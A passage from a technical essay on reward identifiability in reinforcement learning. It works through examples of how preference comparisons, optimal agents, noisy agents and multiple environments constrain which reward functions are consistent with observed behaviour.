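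| Fragments, without noise | At least positive scaling, and at most any increasing change that keeps zero at zero |

The potential has to be equal on all starting states because shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every path that starts in s₀. Suppose a path from A has a return of 2 and a path from B has a return of 3. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 changes the returns to 2 and 1, which reverses their order. An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal this shaping, because the agent can't choose where it starts, but comparisons between paths from A and paths from B do reveal it.

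Comparing fragments reveals any shaping, because a fragment can stop before the leftover potential shrinks to zero. It also reveals whether a step's reward is positive, negative or zero, since the judge can compare the step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. A monotone change of the rewards must therefore map zero to zero to leave these comparisons unchanged.

The environment determines how much freedom remains between the two limits for noiseless fragments. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once earns the same as taking the first twice, and only scaling the rewards preserves this tie. For the opposite limit, they use an environment with a single non-zero reward, where every permitted change is already a scaling. A clearer example is an agent that earns 0, 2 or 3 on its first step and nothing afterwards.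 Cubing these rewards changes no comparison, because no two non-zero rewards are ever added together.

For noiseless rankings of whole paths, they left open whether any environment rules out all zero-preserving monotone changes except scaling. An environment with one state, γ = ½ and three actions that earn 0, 2 and 3 does so. The paths that earn 2, 2, 2, … and 3, 0, 3, 0, … tie in this environment, so a change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the ranking must also keep the other two rewards in the ratio 2 to 3.

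### An order is not enough when outcomes are uncertain

The difference between ordinal and cardinal information matters when an agent has to act under uncertainty. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can choose a safe action, which earns 0, or a risky one, which wins or loses with equal probability. A loss earns −10. If a win earns 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice, but if a win earns 9, it earns −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. In both cases winning ranks first, safety second and losing last, so the agent can't work out which action is better from the ranking alone.

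Knox and colleagues propose that people may instead judge the quality of the decisions. They define the regret of a path as the total amount by which its actions fall short of the best available expected return. If a win earns 11, the risky action has a regret of 0 even when it loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. If a win earns 9, these regrets are swapped. A noiseless ranking by regret therefore identifies the optimal action in this example, and Knox and colleagues prove that it does so in general. The model assumes that the judge has, in effect, already weighed the gambles and can recognise a good decision. In a simulated delivery task, it predicted people's choices better than a model based on the sum of rewards.

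Policies are gambles over paths, but a single environment allows only some of the possible gambles. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and a third change, which moves reward between the outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. In the example above, the risky action could earn 0.5 whether it wins or loses, instead of 11 or −10. The ranking of policies would stay the same because no policy can choose the win without risking the loss. A judge who compares a certain win with a certain loss would notice the change.

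Comparing sums over separate tasks requires knowing the amounts as well as the order, just as comparing averages over chance does. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two language models on three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other improves the style of two answers, with each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only which response is better on each prompt can always select the best model.

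### Why a judge's mistakes are informative

A judge who never errs always prefers a return of 3 to a return of 2, and still does if both returns are cubed, to 27 and 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge instead chooses the first of two paths with odds e^(βd), where d is the first path's return minus the second's and β is a known positive number. With β = 1, the judge prefers 3 to 2 about 73% of the time but prefers 27 to 8 almost always, so we can distinguish the original returns from their cubes by how often the judge chooses each path.

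An observer can recover the difference between the returns by taking the logarithm of the odds and dividing by β. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that such comparisons therefore determine the optimal policy, provided the judge sees everything that happens. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment gives the reward of that step. If β is 1 and the judge prefers the step 88% of the time, its reward is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. An observer who doesn't know β can recover only β times the reward, so the reward is again determined only up to scale.

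Judges usually compare fragments of equal length, which reveals less about the reward. Knox and colleagues note that, without discounting, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both sums equally and so doesn't change how often judges prefer each fragment. As we saw earlier, such a constant can change the optimal policy where episodes can end early, so these comparisons may not determine what the agent should do.

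The method also depends on knowing the form of the noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who pay more attention to some pairs than to others and may lean towards one option by default. The log-odds are then the difference in reward times an attention factor, plus a default. If the log-odds are 1, the reward difference could be 1 with full attention and no default, or 5 with an attention factor of 0.2 and no default. It could also be −1 with full attention and a default of 2, and then the judge usually picks the worse option. When the defaults can take any value, every set of rewards fits the frequencies, and more comparisons of the same kind don't help.

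Whitfill and Slocum argue that the Bradley–Terry model misrepresents what matters to people. Almost everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so under the model these improvements would be equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate how often people choose one answer over the other.

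Five people gave over 25,000 judgments of how much they would pay to replace one response with another. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained only on which response was better. The comparison favours the first model because it was tested on the same kind of answer it had learned from. The approach also assumes that an improvement worth $5 is exactly five times as valuable as one worth $1, and it relies on what participants said they would pay, since they spent no money.

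## An optimal agent observed in one environment

An observer who only watches an agent can learn only from the choices that the environment offers, whereas a judge can answer any question the observer asks. A case small enough to solve by hand shows how much the agent's choices reveal about the reward.

### Three positions on a line

An agent lives on a line with positions 1, 2 and 3. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, but it can't move off either end. The reward for a step depends only on the position the agent occupies, so a reward function is a list (R1, R2, R3). The discount factor γ is 0.5. Wherever it starts, the agent goes to position 3 and stays there.

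Staying at 3 earns R3 + ½R3 + ¼R3 + … = 2R3. Working backwards from there gives the values of the three positions under this policy:

- V3 = 2R3
- V2 = R2 + ½V3 = R2 + R3
- V1 = R1 + ½V2 = R1 + ½(R2 + R3)

The current step earns the same reward whatever the agent does next, so an optimal agent moves to the reachable position with the highest value. At position 3, it stays instead of moving left, so V3 ≥ V2, which simplifies to R3 ≥ R2. At position 1, it moves right instead of staying, so V2 ≥ V1, which simplifies to R1 ≤ (R2 + R3)/2. At position 2, it prefers V3 to both V2 and V1, which follows from the other two comparisons. A policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it, so the rewards that fit are exactly those with

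R3 ≥ R2 and R1 ≤ (R2 + R3)/2.

The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−3, −5, 1) both fit the behaviour. Under the first, the values of the three positions are 0.5, 1 and 2, and the agent is indifferent between occupying position 1 and position 2. Under the second, the values are −5, −4 and 2, and the agent dislikes position 2 more than position 1 but crosses it to reach position 3. The reward (−5, −3, 1) also fits, and under it the agent dislikes position 1 more than position 2. The behaviour therefore shows that no position has a higher reward than position 3, but not which of the other two the agent prefers.

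Each reward can be treated as a point in three-dimensional space, which each inequality cuts in half along a plane. The two planes meet at right angles along the line of constant rewards. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, seeing the complete policy rules out three quarters of the draws.

Much of the remaining freedom is in the reward's scale and shift. Subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the range turns every non-constant reward that fits the behaviour into either (0, b, 1), with b between 0 and 1, or (a, 0, 1), with a between 0 and ½. For example, (−3, −5, 1) becomes (⅓, 0, 1). After this rescaling, only one number, a or b, remains unknown.

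The answer also depends on the discount factor γ, because the second inequality is, in general, R1 ≤ (1 − γ)R2 + γR3. With γ = 0.1, an agent with rewards (−3, −5, 1) would stay at position 1, because −3 is more than 0.9 · (−5) + 0.1 · 1 = −4.4.

### The general inequalities

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found the corresponding inequalities for any finite environment. Let P_π be the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows its policy π from s, and let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a. With the state rewards in a vector R, the Bellman equation is V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, gives the resulting theorem: the policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

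(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The left side is the expected value of the next state under the policy minus its expected value after action a. On the line, these entries are V2 − V1, V3 − V2 and V3 − V1.

The inequalities are linear in R, so any average of two fitting rewards also fits. Constant rewards, including the all-zero one, always satisfy them, so Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. They look for a reward that makes the observed action much better than the next best one, and they penalise large rewards, which favours solutions with many zeros. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this as maximizing the sum over states of the gap in next-state value between the observed action and the next best action, minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards.

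On the line, the gaps are V2 − V1 at position 1 and V3 − V2 at each of the other two. Their sum is

2.5 · R3 − 1.5 · R2 − R1.

If the rewards have to lie between −1 and 1, the choice of λ decides the answer:

| Penalty λ | Selected reward (R1, R2, R3) |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | (0, −1, 1) |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Above 2.5 | (0, 0, 0) |

Under the reward in the second row, V1 and V2 are both zero, so the observed move from position 1 is only as good as staying. A heavy penalty brings back the all-zero solution that the rule was meant to avoid. If the agent's true reward is (−3, −5, 1), the rule fails to recover it, even up to scale and shift, unless λ is exactly 1 or 1.5, where a range of rewards ties. The rule picks a reward that is easy to describe, but the agent's behaviour gives no reason to prefer that reward to the others.

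Many researchers now try to describe the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, called the feasible reward set, and leave choosing among them until later. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that an observer with a fixed set of recordings may never learn what the agent would do in states it doesn't visit. They therefore require the policy to be optimal only from the agent's starting states. Suppose the agent on the line always starts at position 2. We can then infer only that R3 is at least as large as R1 and R2, and the share of randomly drawn rewards that fit rises from a quarter to a third. The reward (0.8, 0, 1) now fits, although an agent with this reward would stay at position 1 if we placed it there.

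Other agents with the same reward can narrow the set of candidate rewards, even if they act badly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume the observer knows that each agent's return is at most ε below the best possible. To test a candidate reward r, they look for a function v of the state such that r(s, a) plus the discounted expected v of the next state never exceeds v(s). This makes v at least as high as the best attainable value. If an agent's return is within ε of v at the starting state, the agent is therefore at most ε short of optimal, and r passes the test.

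Suppose a second agent on the line stands still at position 1. It loses (R2 + R3)/2 − R1 in return compared with walking to position 3. With the lowest reward set to 0 and the highest to 1, this loss is 0.5 for the reward (0, 0, 1) but only about 0.17 for (⅓, 0, 1). If we know that the loss is at most 0.2, only the rewards (a, 0, 1) with a between 0.3 and 0.5 remain. Kim and colleagues prove that observing a new agent always shrinks the set of possible rewards if the agent takes actions that no earlier agent has taken and its ε is small enough. A constant reward is still consistent with every such observation, so they too need an extra criterion to avoid selecting one.

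### Every reward with the same optimal actions

An agent that is indifferent between two actions may happen to take only one of them. Skalse and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action it never takes is strictly worse. On the line, both inequalities then become strict, and constant rewards no longer fit the behaviour. Without this assumption, rewards that could produce the same behaviour don't form equivalence classes. The zero reward could produce the same behaviour as a reward for being at position 1, or as a reward for being at position 3, but those two rewards can't produce the same behaviour as each other.

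With the assumption, Skalse and colleagues describe the class exactly, for rewards R(s, a, s′) that can depend on the whole step. A reward R′ has the same optimal actions as the original reward if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

expected value of [ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under the original reward. A change from the original reward to such an R′ is an optimality-preserving transformation. Since at least one action in each state reaches equality, Ψ satisfies the Bellman equation for the best attainable values under R′, so Ψ is the new optimal value function.

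The condition also works as a recipe for constructing such rewards. Choose any Ψ at all, give each optimal action an expected reward of Ψ(s) minus the discounted expected Ψ of the next state, and give every other action less than that. On the line, we might choose Ψ = (8, 4, 0):

- Moving right must earn 8 − ½ · 4 = 6 from position 1 and 4 − ½ · 0 = 4 from position 2. Staying at position 3 must earn 0.
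- Staying must earn less than 4 at position 1 and less than 2 at position 2. Moving left must earn less than 0 from position 2 and less than −2 from position 3.

This agent is rewarded only for moving towards position 3. It still goes there and stays, although that position now has the lowest value.

The recipe has seven free numbers: three values of Ψ and the shortfalls of the four non-optimal actions. The three positions also have seven available actions in total, so observing the policy restricts the range of the expected rewards but doesn't reduce the number of unknowns. Shaping changes Ψ but not the shortfalls, and positive scaling multiplies all the shortfalls by the same factor. An optimality-preserving transformation can change each shortfall separately, as long as it remains positive.

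### Moving reward between outcomes

The condition depends only on each action's expected reward, so it also permits the change we saw with rankings of policies, which moves reward between an action's outcomes without changing the average. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. It includes any change to the reward for an outcome that can't occur. Redistribution doesn't affect Q-values, so even an observer who knew all of them couldn't detect it.

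This freedom is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can ruin a learned reward in a new one. Suppose the floor at position 2 is slippery, so that moving right succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The true reward for this action is zero in both cases. An observer might instead infer a reward of 25 for arriving at position 3 and −225 for slipping, because the average is still

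0.9 · 25 − 0.1 · 225 = 0.

If the floor gets wetter and the agent slips half the time, the inferred average becomes ½ · 25 − ½ · 225 = −100. An agent trained on the inferred reward may then stay at position 2. Reversing both signs makes the average +100, and the agent would keep trying to cross.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can take any size and either sign. Given any target number for each state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some redistribution of the true reward has these numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment. To prove this, they solve two linear equations for each such state and action, one to keep the average reward in the old environment and one to set it in the new. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other.

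The theorem allows rewards of any size, however, and a small change in the environment can require enormous ones. If the slipping rate rises only from 10% to 11%, the inferred rewards have to be 1,000 and −9,000 to bring the average down to −100. An observer who knows that rewards lie between −1 and 1 can be wrong about this action's average reward by only about 0.011. The theorem also requires the reward to depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action. It therefore played no part in the original example, where the reward depended only on the agent's position.

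### Rising value and falling Lyapunov functions

When the reward depends only on position, as in the original example, the optimality conditions reduce to V1 ≤ V2 ≤ V3, so the value never falls along the observed route. If both inequalities are strict, −V falls at every step until the agent reaches position 3, which makes −V a Lyapunov function of the closed-loop system 1 → 2 → 3. Adding the constant V3 gives W = V3 − V, which is zero at position 3. For the reward (0, 0, 1), the values of W are 1.5, 1 and 0, and for (−3, −5, 1) they are 7, 6 and 0.

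Every Lyapunov function of this system also gives a fitting reward. Take any W with W1 > W2 > W3 = 0, choose R3, and calculate the other rewards from

R(s) = R3 − W(s) + ½W(next position).

This is the Bellman equation rearranged. Apart from the added constant, the reward is a linear function of W, and the amounts by which W falls at the two steps are the margins in the two reward inequalities:

W2 − W3 = R3 − R2 and W1 − W2 = (R2 + R3)/2 − R1.

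Apart from ties and an added constant, the reward therefore has exactly the same ambiguity as the Lyapunov function. All three positions lie on one path, so every Lyapunov function ranks them in the same order, and any two Lyapunov functions are monotone reparametrizations of each other. For example, squaring (1.5, 1, 0) gives (2.25, 1, 0), which corresponds to the reward (−0.75, 0, 1) if R3 stays at 1. An observer learns the order of the three values but not of the three rewards.

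One half of this match holds more widely. In any deterministic environment where rewards depend only on the state and the agent can always stay where it is, the value under an optimal policy never falls along the agent's path, because if it did, the agent would do better to stay. An optimal agent in such an environment would never take the earlier path, where the discounted future cost rose from 6 to 10. If that path's costs of 1 and 10 belong to states, staying in the first state costs only 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, compared with 6 for taking the path.

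When the agent is rewarded for each step, its value V falls from 8 to 4 to 0 along the route. V is therefore a Lyapunov function, and −V is not, because it rises.

### An option the agent doesn't take

Now add an action that takes the agent directly from position 1 to position 3, again with rewards that depend only on position. Suppose the agent ignores it and walks through position 2 as before. At position 1, it now prefers position 2 to position 3, so V2 ≥ V3. Staying at position 3 still requires V3 ≥ V2, so the two values must be equal, and the rewards that fit are those with

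R2 = R3 ≥ R1.

The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−3, −5, 1) no longer fit, but (0, 1, 1) does. The set of rewards that fit has shrunk from a solid wedge to half of a plane, so a randomly drawn reward has probability zero of fitting.

The closed-loop system still goes from 1 to 2 to 3, so (7, 6, 0) is still one of its Lyapunov functions. But V2 = V3 for every fitting reward, so −V doesn't fall on the last step, and rewards and Lyapunov functions no longer correspond.

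If we assume, as Skalse and colleagues do, that the agent takes each optimal action some of the time, then no reward that depends only on position fits the behaviour. When R2 = R3, an agent at position 2 is indifferent between staying and moving on, so we should sometimes see it stay. An observer who makes this assumption would conclude that the reward also depends on the step. For example, the agent might have the reward (0, 0, 1) for positions and lose more than 0.5 each time it jumps.

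If the agent had taken the direct route instead, the rewards that fit its behaviour would again have matched the Lyapunov functions. The fitting rewards would be those in which no position has a higher reward than position 3, and −V would be a Lyapunov function of the new motion, again up to ties. Positions 1 and 2 would no longer lie on the same path, so their order would be unconstrained in both the rewards and the Lyapunov functions.

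### Watching the same agent elsewhere

Rewards that fit the observed behaviour can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, conclude that carrying behaviour over to a new environment requires a further criterion for choosing among policies. An observer who can watch the agent in the new environment can instead use these differences to learn more about the reward.

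Suppose the agent has the original three actions, but a wall separates positions 2 and 3. An agent with the reward (−3, −5, 1) will go from position 2 to position 1 and stay there, whereas one with (−5, −3, 1) will go from position 1 to position 2 and stay there. If we see the agent choose position 1, then apart from scale and shift its reward is (a, 0, 1) with a between 0 and ½. To find a, we can offer the agent at position 1 a choice between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leaves it permanently at position 2 with probability α and at position 3 otherwise. The agent prefers to stay if a is more than 1 − α. Each choice can halve the range of possible values, so ten choices are enough to find a to within 0.0005.

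These are the gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern's judge faced, except that the agent answers by acting. Amin and Singh turn the idea into a general method for rewards that depend only on the state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which of each pair to occupy. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so the number of candidates for the best state halves with each environment. The same procedure finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent, in every other state, a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts all the probabilities in parallel. The number of environments needed for d states and an accuracy of ε grows only as log(d/ε).

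The method recovers the reward up to positive scaling and an added constant, and Amin and Singh prove that no set of environments can reveal more. They call this remaining ambiguity representational, because it concerns only the units in which we write the reward, and they call ambiguity that further environments can remove experimental. Shaping adds no ambiguity here, because the reward depends only on the current state, while a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) generally also depends on the next state. Only a constant Φ avoids this in every environment. If the reward could depend on the step from s to s′, no number of environments with the same discount factor could rule out shaping.

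A constant reward also survives every experiment, so Amin and Singh require their method to succeed only for agents whose reward isn't constant.

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to expect experimenters to set every transition probability, so they also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a place x. It might also get a smaller reward at another place y, but its behaviour in the first maze doesn't show whether it does. Its behaviour in a second maze reveals that y is rewarding, and a third maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If γ were 0.8 and the agent collected nothing on the way, this preference would mean that the reward at y is at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x. Varying the distances can therefore reveal the relative sizes of rewards, as gambles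 can, and as discounting did in comparisons between paths.

Amin and Singh ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where one position had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried Ng and Russell's selection rule on 100 different mazes, one at a time, with a range of penalties. Even the best combination of maze and penalty got some position's reward wrong by more than 5. They also propose choosing each new maze to rule out as large a share of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and prove that the number of mazes this needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible strategy.

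An experimenter who can add known rewards can determine the scale too. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose reward in each task is the sum of a private reward, which is the same in every task, and a task reward, which the observer knows. Two private rewards lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. On the line, we could let the agent choose at positions 1 and 2 between staying and moving to position 3 for good, and add a bonus for staying. An agent with the reward (−3, −5, 1) would stay at position 1 once the bonus exceeded 4, and at position 2 once it exceeded 6. These thresholds give the differences between the rewards in the same units as the bonus. Since we can adjust the bonuses at all positions at once, the number of demonstrations we need depends on the accuracy we want but not on the number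 of states.

Usually, though, the observer can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues also study a machine that acts on a person's behalf in whatever tasks come up, and receives a demonstration only when its own policy falls short by more than ε. If the same task keeps coming up, the machine may never identify the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration and needs no further correction. For d unknown reward parameters, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, however the tasks are chosen. They also prove that every algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case.

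## An agent whose choices are noisy

Like the noisy judge, an agent that sometimes takes a worse action can reveal more about its rewards than one that never does, provided we know how the probability of a mistake depends on how much worse the action is.

In the standard model, the agent values randomness as well as reward. In each state it collects a bonus of λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a) ln π(a). The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. We call λ the noise strength. Let V(s) be the highest attainable discounted sum of rewards and bonuses from state s, and let Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ · (expected V(s′)), where f(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. The optimal policy and its value function are then

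π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ ln Σ e^(Q(s, a)/λ).

The probability of an action grows exponentially with its advantage, Q − V. As λ shrinks to zero, the agent becomes strictly optimal.

Economists derive the same formula from a different model. Their agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give identical behaviour if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities. An observer therefore can't distinguish, from states and actions alone, an agent that randomizes on purpose from one that responds to hidden shocks.

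### One reward for every value function

Taking logarithms of the policy gives

λ ln π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γ · (expected V(s′)) − V(s).

The observer knows the left side but neither f nor V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy with v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v(s′)).

No other reward is possible, because this is the previous equation solved for f. To check that this reward works, suppose v is its value function. Then Q(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s), and the formula for V gives v(s) + λ ln Σ π(a|s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the logarithm is zero and we get v(s) back. The formula leaves no other function unchanged, because applying it to two different functions shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ.

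With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n(k − 1) in total, which leaves n free numbers, one per state. If two rewards fit the same policy, their difference is a shaping term whose potential is minus the difference between their value functions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) concludes that potential shaping is the only change that preserves the policy of such an agent. This is true of each action's expected reward, but moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing that expectation also preserves the policy.

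The optimal agent on the line left seven numbers undetermined: three values and the shortfalls of four non-optimal actions. A noisy agent would reveal all four shortfalls by how rarely it took those actions, leaving only the three values undetermined.

A smaller example has two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other, and it stays with probability 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. The table gives the rewards for two choices of v, written as (v(A), v(B)).

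| Action | Observed probability | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Move from A to B | 0.8 | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| Stay in B | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Move from B to A | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.30 |

For example, with v(B) = 2 the reward for staying in B is ln 0.9 + 2 − ½ · 2 = 0.89.

In A, the agent is four times as likely to move as to stay, so moving has a Q-value ln 4, or about 1.39, higher. If v = (0, 0), this gap comes entirely from the immediate reward. If v = (0, 2), being in B contributes 1 and the immediate reward only 0.39. If v = (0, 4), moving has a lower immediate reward than staying, −2.22 against −1.61, and the agent favours moving only because of later rewards. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show which action has the higher immediate reward.

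The agent's behaviour doesn't show which state has the higher value either. For the optimal agent on the line, −V was a Lyapunov function (apart from ties) as long as the reward depended only on position. Here the reward can depend on the action, and any value function is consistent with the behaviour.

With v = (0, 0), the reward is the logarithm of the policy, and the agent gains nothing by looking ahead. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods treat an action's probability as proportional to e raised to its reward, which amounts to assuming that the agent is shortsighted in this way.

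As with the noisy judge, we can find the scale of the reward only if we know the noise strength, because doubling λ, f and v together leaves the policy unchanged. With λ fixed at 1, scaling the reward changes behaviour. Doubling the rewards in the column for v = (0, 0) would raise the agent's probability of leaving A from 80% to about 95%. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting λ to 1, which makes the noise strength the unit of reward.

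### A second agent with the same reward

The policy depends only on the sum of immediate reward and future value, so it leaves v undetermined. A second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment combines the two differently. Cao and colleagues prove that if the difference is large enough, in a sense they define, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

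In outline, we write the formula for f once for each agent and equate the two expressions. This gives one linear equation for each state and action, with the two value functions v and ṽ as unknowns. Suppose two pairs of value functions solve these equations, and let w and w̃ be the differences between them. The logarithms cancel, leaving

w(s) − γ · (expected w(s′)) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · (expected w̃(s′)) for every state and action,

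where each expectation uses that agent's own environment. Constant functions can always satisfy this. Cao and colleagues call the two problems value-distinguishing if every solution has at least one of w and w̃ constant. If one is constant, the other must be as well, so v is determined up to a constant, and hence so is f.

We can check the condition on the example with a second discount factor of 0.9. Staying gives 0.5w = 0.1w̃ in both states, so w̃ = 5w. Moving from A gives w(A) − 0.5w(B) = 5w(A) − 4.5w(B), which implies w(A) = w(B), so the condition holds.

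To see how the method recovers a reward, suppose the true reward is the one with v = (0, 2). An agent with this reward and a discount factor of 0.9 moves from A about 90.4% of the time and stays in B about 95.5% of the time. If the true reward were the one with v = (0, 0), the second agent would behave exactly like the first, because there would be no future value to discount. Let D = v(B) − v(A) for the first agent, and let D̃ be the same difference for the second.

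- Going from the first agent to the second, the logarithm of the probability of staying rises by 0.059 in B and falls by 0.734 in A. Comparing the two changes gives 0.5D − 0.1D̃ ≈ 0.794.
- The log-odds of moving from A rise from 1.386 to 2.243, so 0.9D̃ − 0.5D ≈ 0.857.

Adding these gives D̃ ≈ 2.06, and then D ≈ 2, as it should be. The remaining equation requires that the log-odds of staying in B also rise by 0.857. If they didn't, no common reward would fit both agents. Two policies can therefore refute the assumption that the agents share a reward and follow this noise model, which one policy can't do.

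In practice we only estimate the probabilities, and Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can amplify errors in these estimates. Solving for D in this example involves dividing by 0.4, the difference between the discount factors. If the discount factors were 0.5 and 0.51, we would divide by 0.01, and small errors in the probabilities could produce an error larger than D itself.

A change of environment alone can also be enough, but we saw that it can't rule out shaping if the reward depends on the next state. Cao and colleagues instead assume that an action earns the same expected reward in both environments, wherever it leads. A shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) generally breaks this assumption, because its expected value changes with the probabilities of the next state. For instance, if moving from A failed half the time in the second environment, two agents with γ = 0.5 would be enough to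 determine the four rewards up to a constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two agents determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations' coefficients has rank 2n − 1, one less than the maximum. The condition can therefore be checked by computing a rank. If the agents differ only in their discount factors, it is enough to choose one action, subtract every other action's transition matrix from its transition matrix, stack the differences, and check that the result has rank n − 1. In the example, subtracting the transition matrix for moving from the one for staying gives the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which has rank 1, as required.

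Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards remain undetermined however many agents we observe. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. An agent that gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day behaves exactly like one that doesn't, whatever its discount factor and even if the weather follows different patterns in different places. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore this bonus, and Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which a reward fitted to two agents also yields the optimal policy in a third environment.

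### Deadlines and rewards that ignore the action

A deadline can replace the second agent. Kuno Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random ones. The reward function must be the same at every step, and the observer must know what reward the agent receives at the end.

Suppose the agent in the example has the reward with v = (0, 2) but only two steps left and nothing to gain afterwards. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, and the agent moves from A about 60% of the time. One step earlier it moves about 79% of the time, because being in B on the last step is worth more than being in A. The log-odds of moving are 0.93 higher on the earlier step, which is γ times the difference between the last-step values of B and A. Behaviour on the last step leaves only that difference and a constant undetermined.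 An agent with v = (0, 0) would move from A 80% of the time on both steps.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a long enough deadline always exists if the agent can get from any state to any other and the lengths of its possible round trips have no common factor greater than 1. But if the agent alternates between two groups of states, adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the other can leave every choice unchanged.

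A single policy can also be enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state. In the example, the same advantage of being in B would then have to account for both the log-odds of moving there from A, which are ln 4, and the log-odds of staying there, which are ln 9. These differ, so no such reward fits. If the agent stayed in B only 80% of the time, the two would be equal, and the reward for B would have to exceed that for A by 2 ln 4, or about 2.77. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for when a reward of this kind exists and when it is unique up to a constant.

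### Choosing one reward by convention or by simplicity

With a single agent and a reward that can depend on the action, the usual solution is to fix some of the rewards in advance. Kang presents a proof by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) that if we know the reward of one action in each state, the policy determines all the other rewards. In the example, if we set the reward for staying to 0 in both states, then v = (3.22, 0.21), and the reward for moving is 2.89 from A and −3.70 from B.

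*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes the convention to allow fixing any weighted average of the rewards in each state. Setting the plain average to zero gives rewards of ±0.62 in A and ±1.03 in B, positive for the more likely action. The paper's method estimates the policy and then solves one linear Bellman equation. In simulations, it recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier method that relies on a single reference action and works poorly when the agent rarely takes that action.

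Kang calls fixing one action's reward a normalization and not a restriction, because it doesn't rule out any policy. But the choice of normalization affects predictions once circumstances change. If the discount factor rises to 0.9, the convention that staying has zero reward predicts that the agent will move from A only about 50% of the time. The agent can collect the reward of 2.89 for leaving only once unless coming back is worthwhile, and a patient agent loses little by waiting. The zero-average convention predicts 82%, and the reward with v = (0, 2) predicts 90%. We therefore need a reason to think a normalization is true before using it to predict behaviour in new circumstances.

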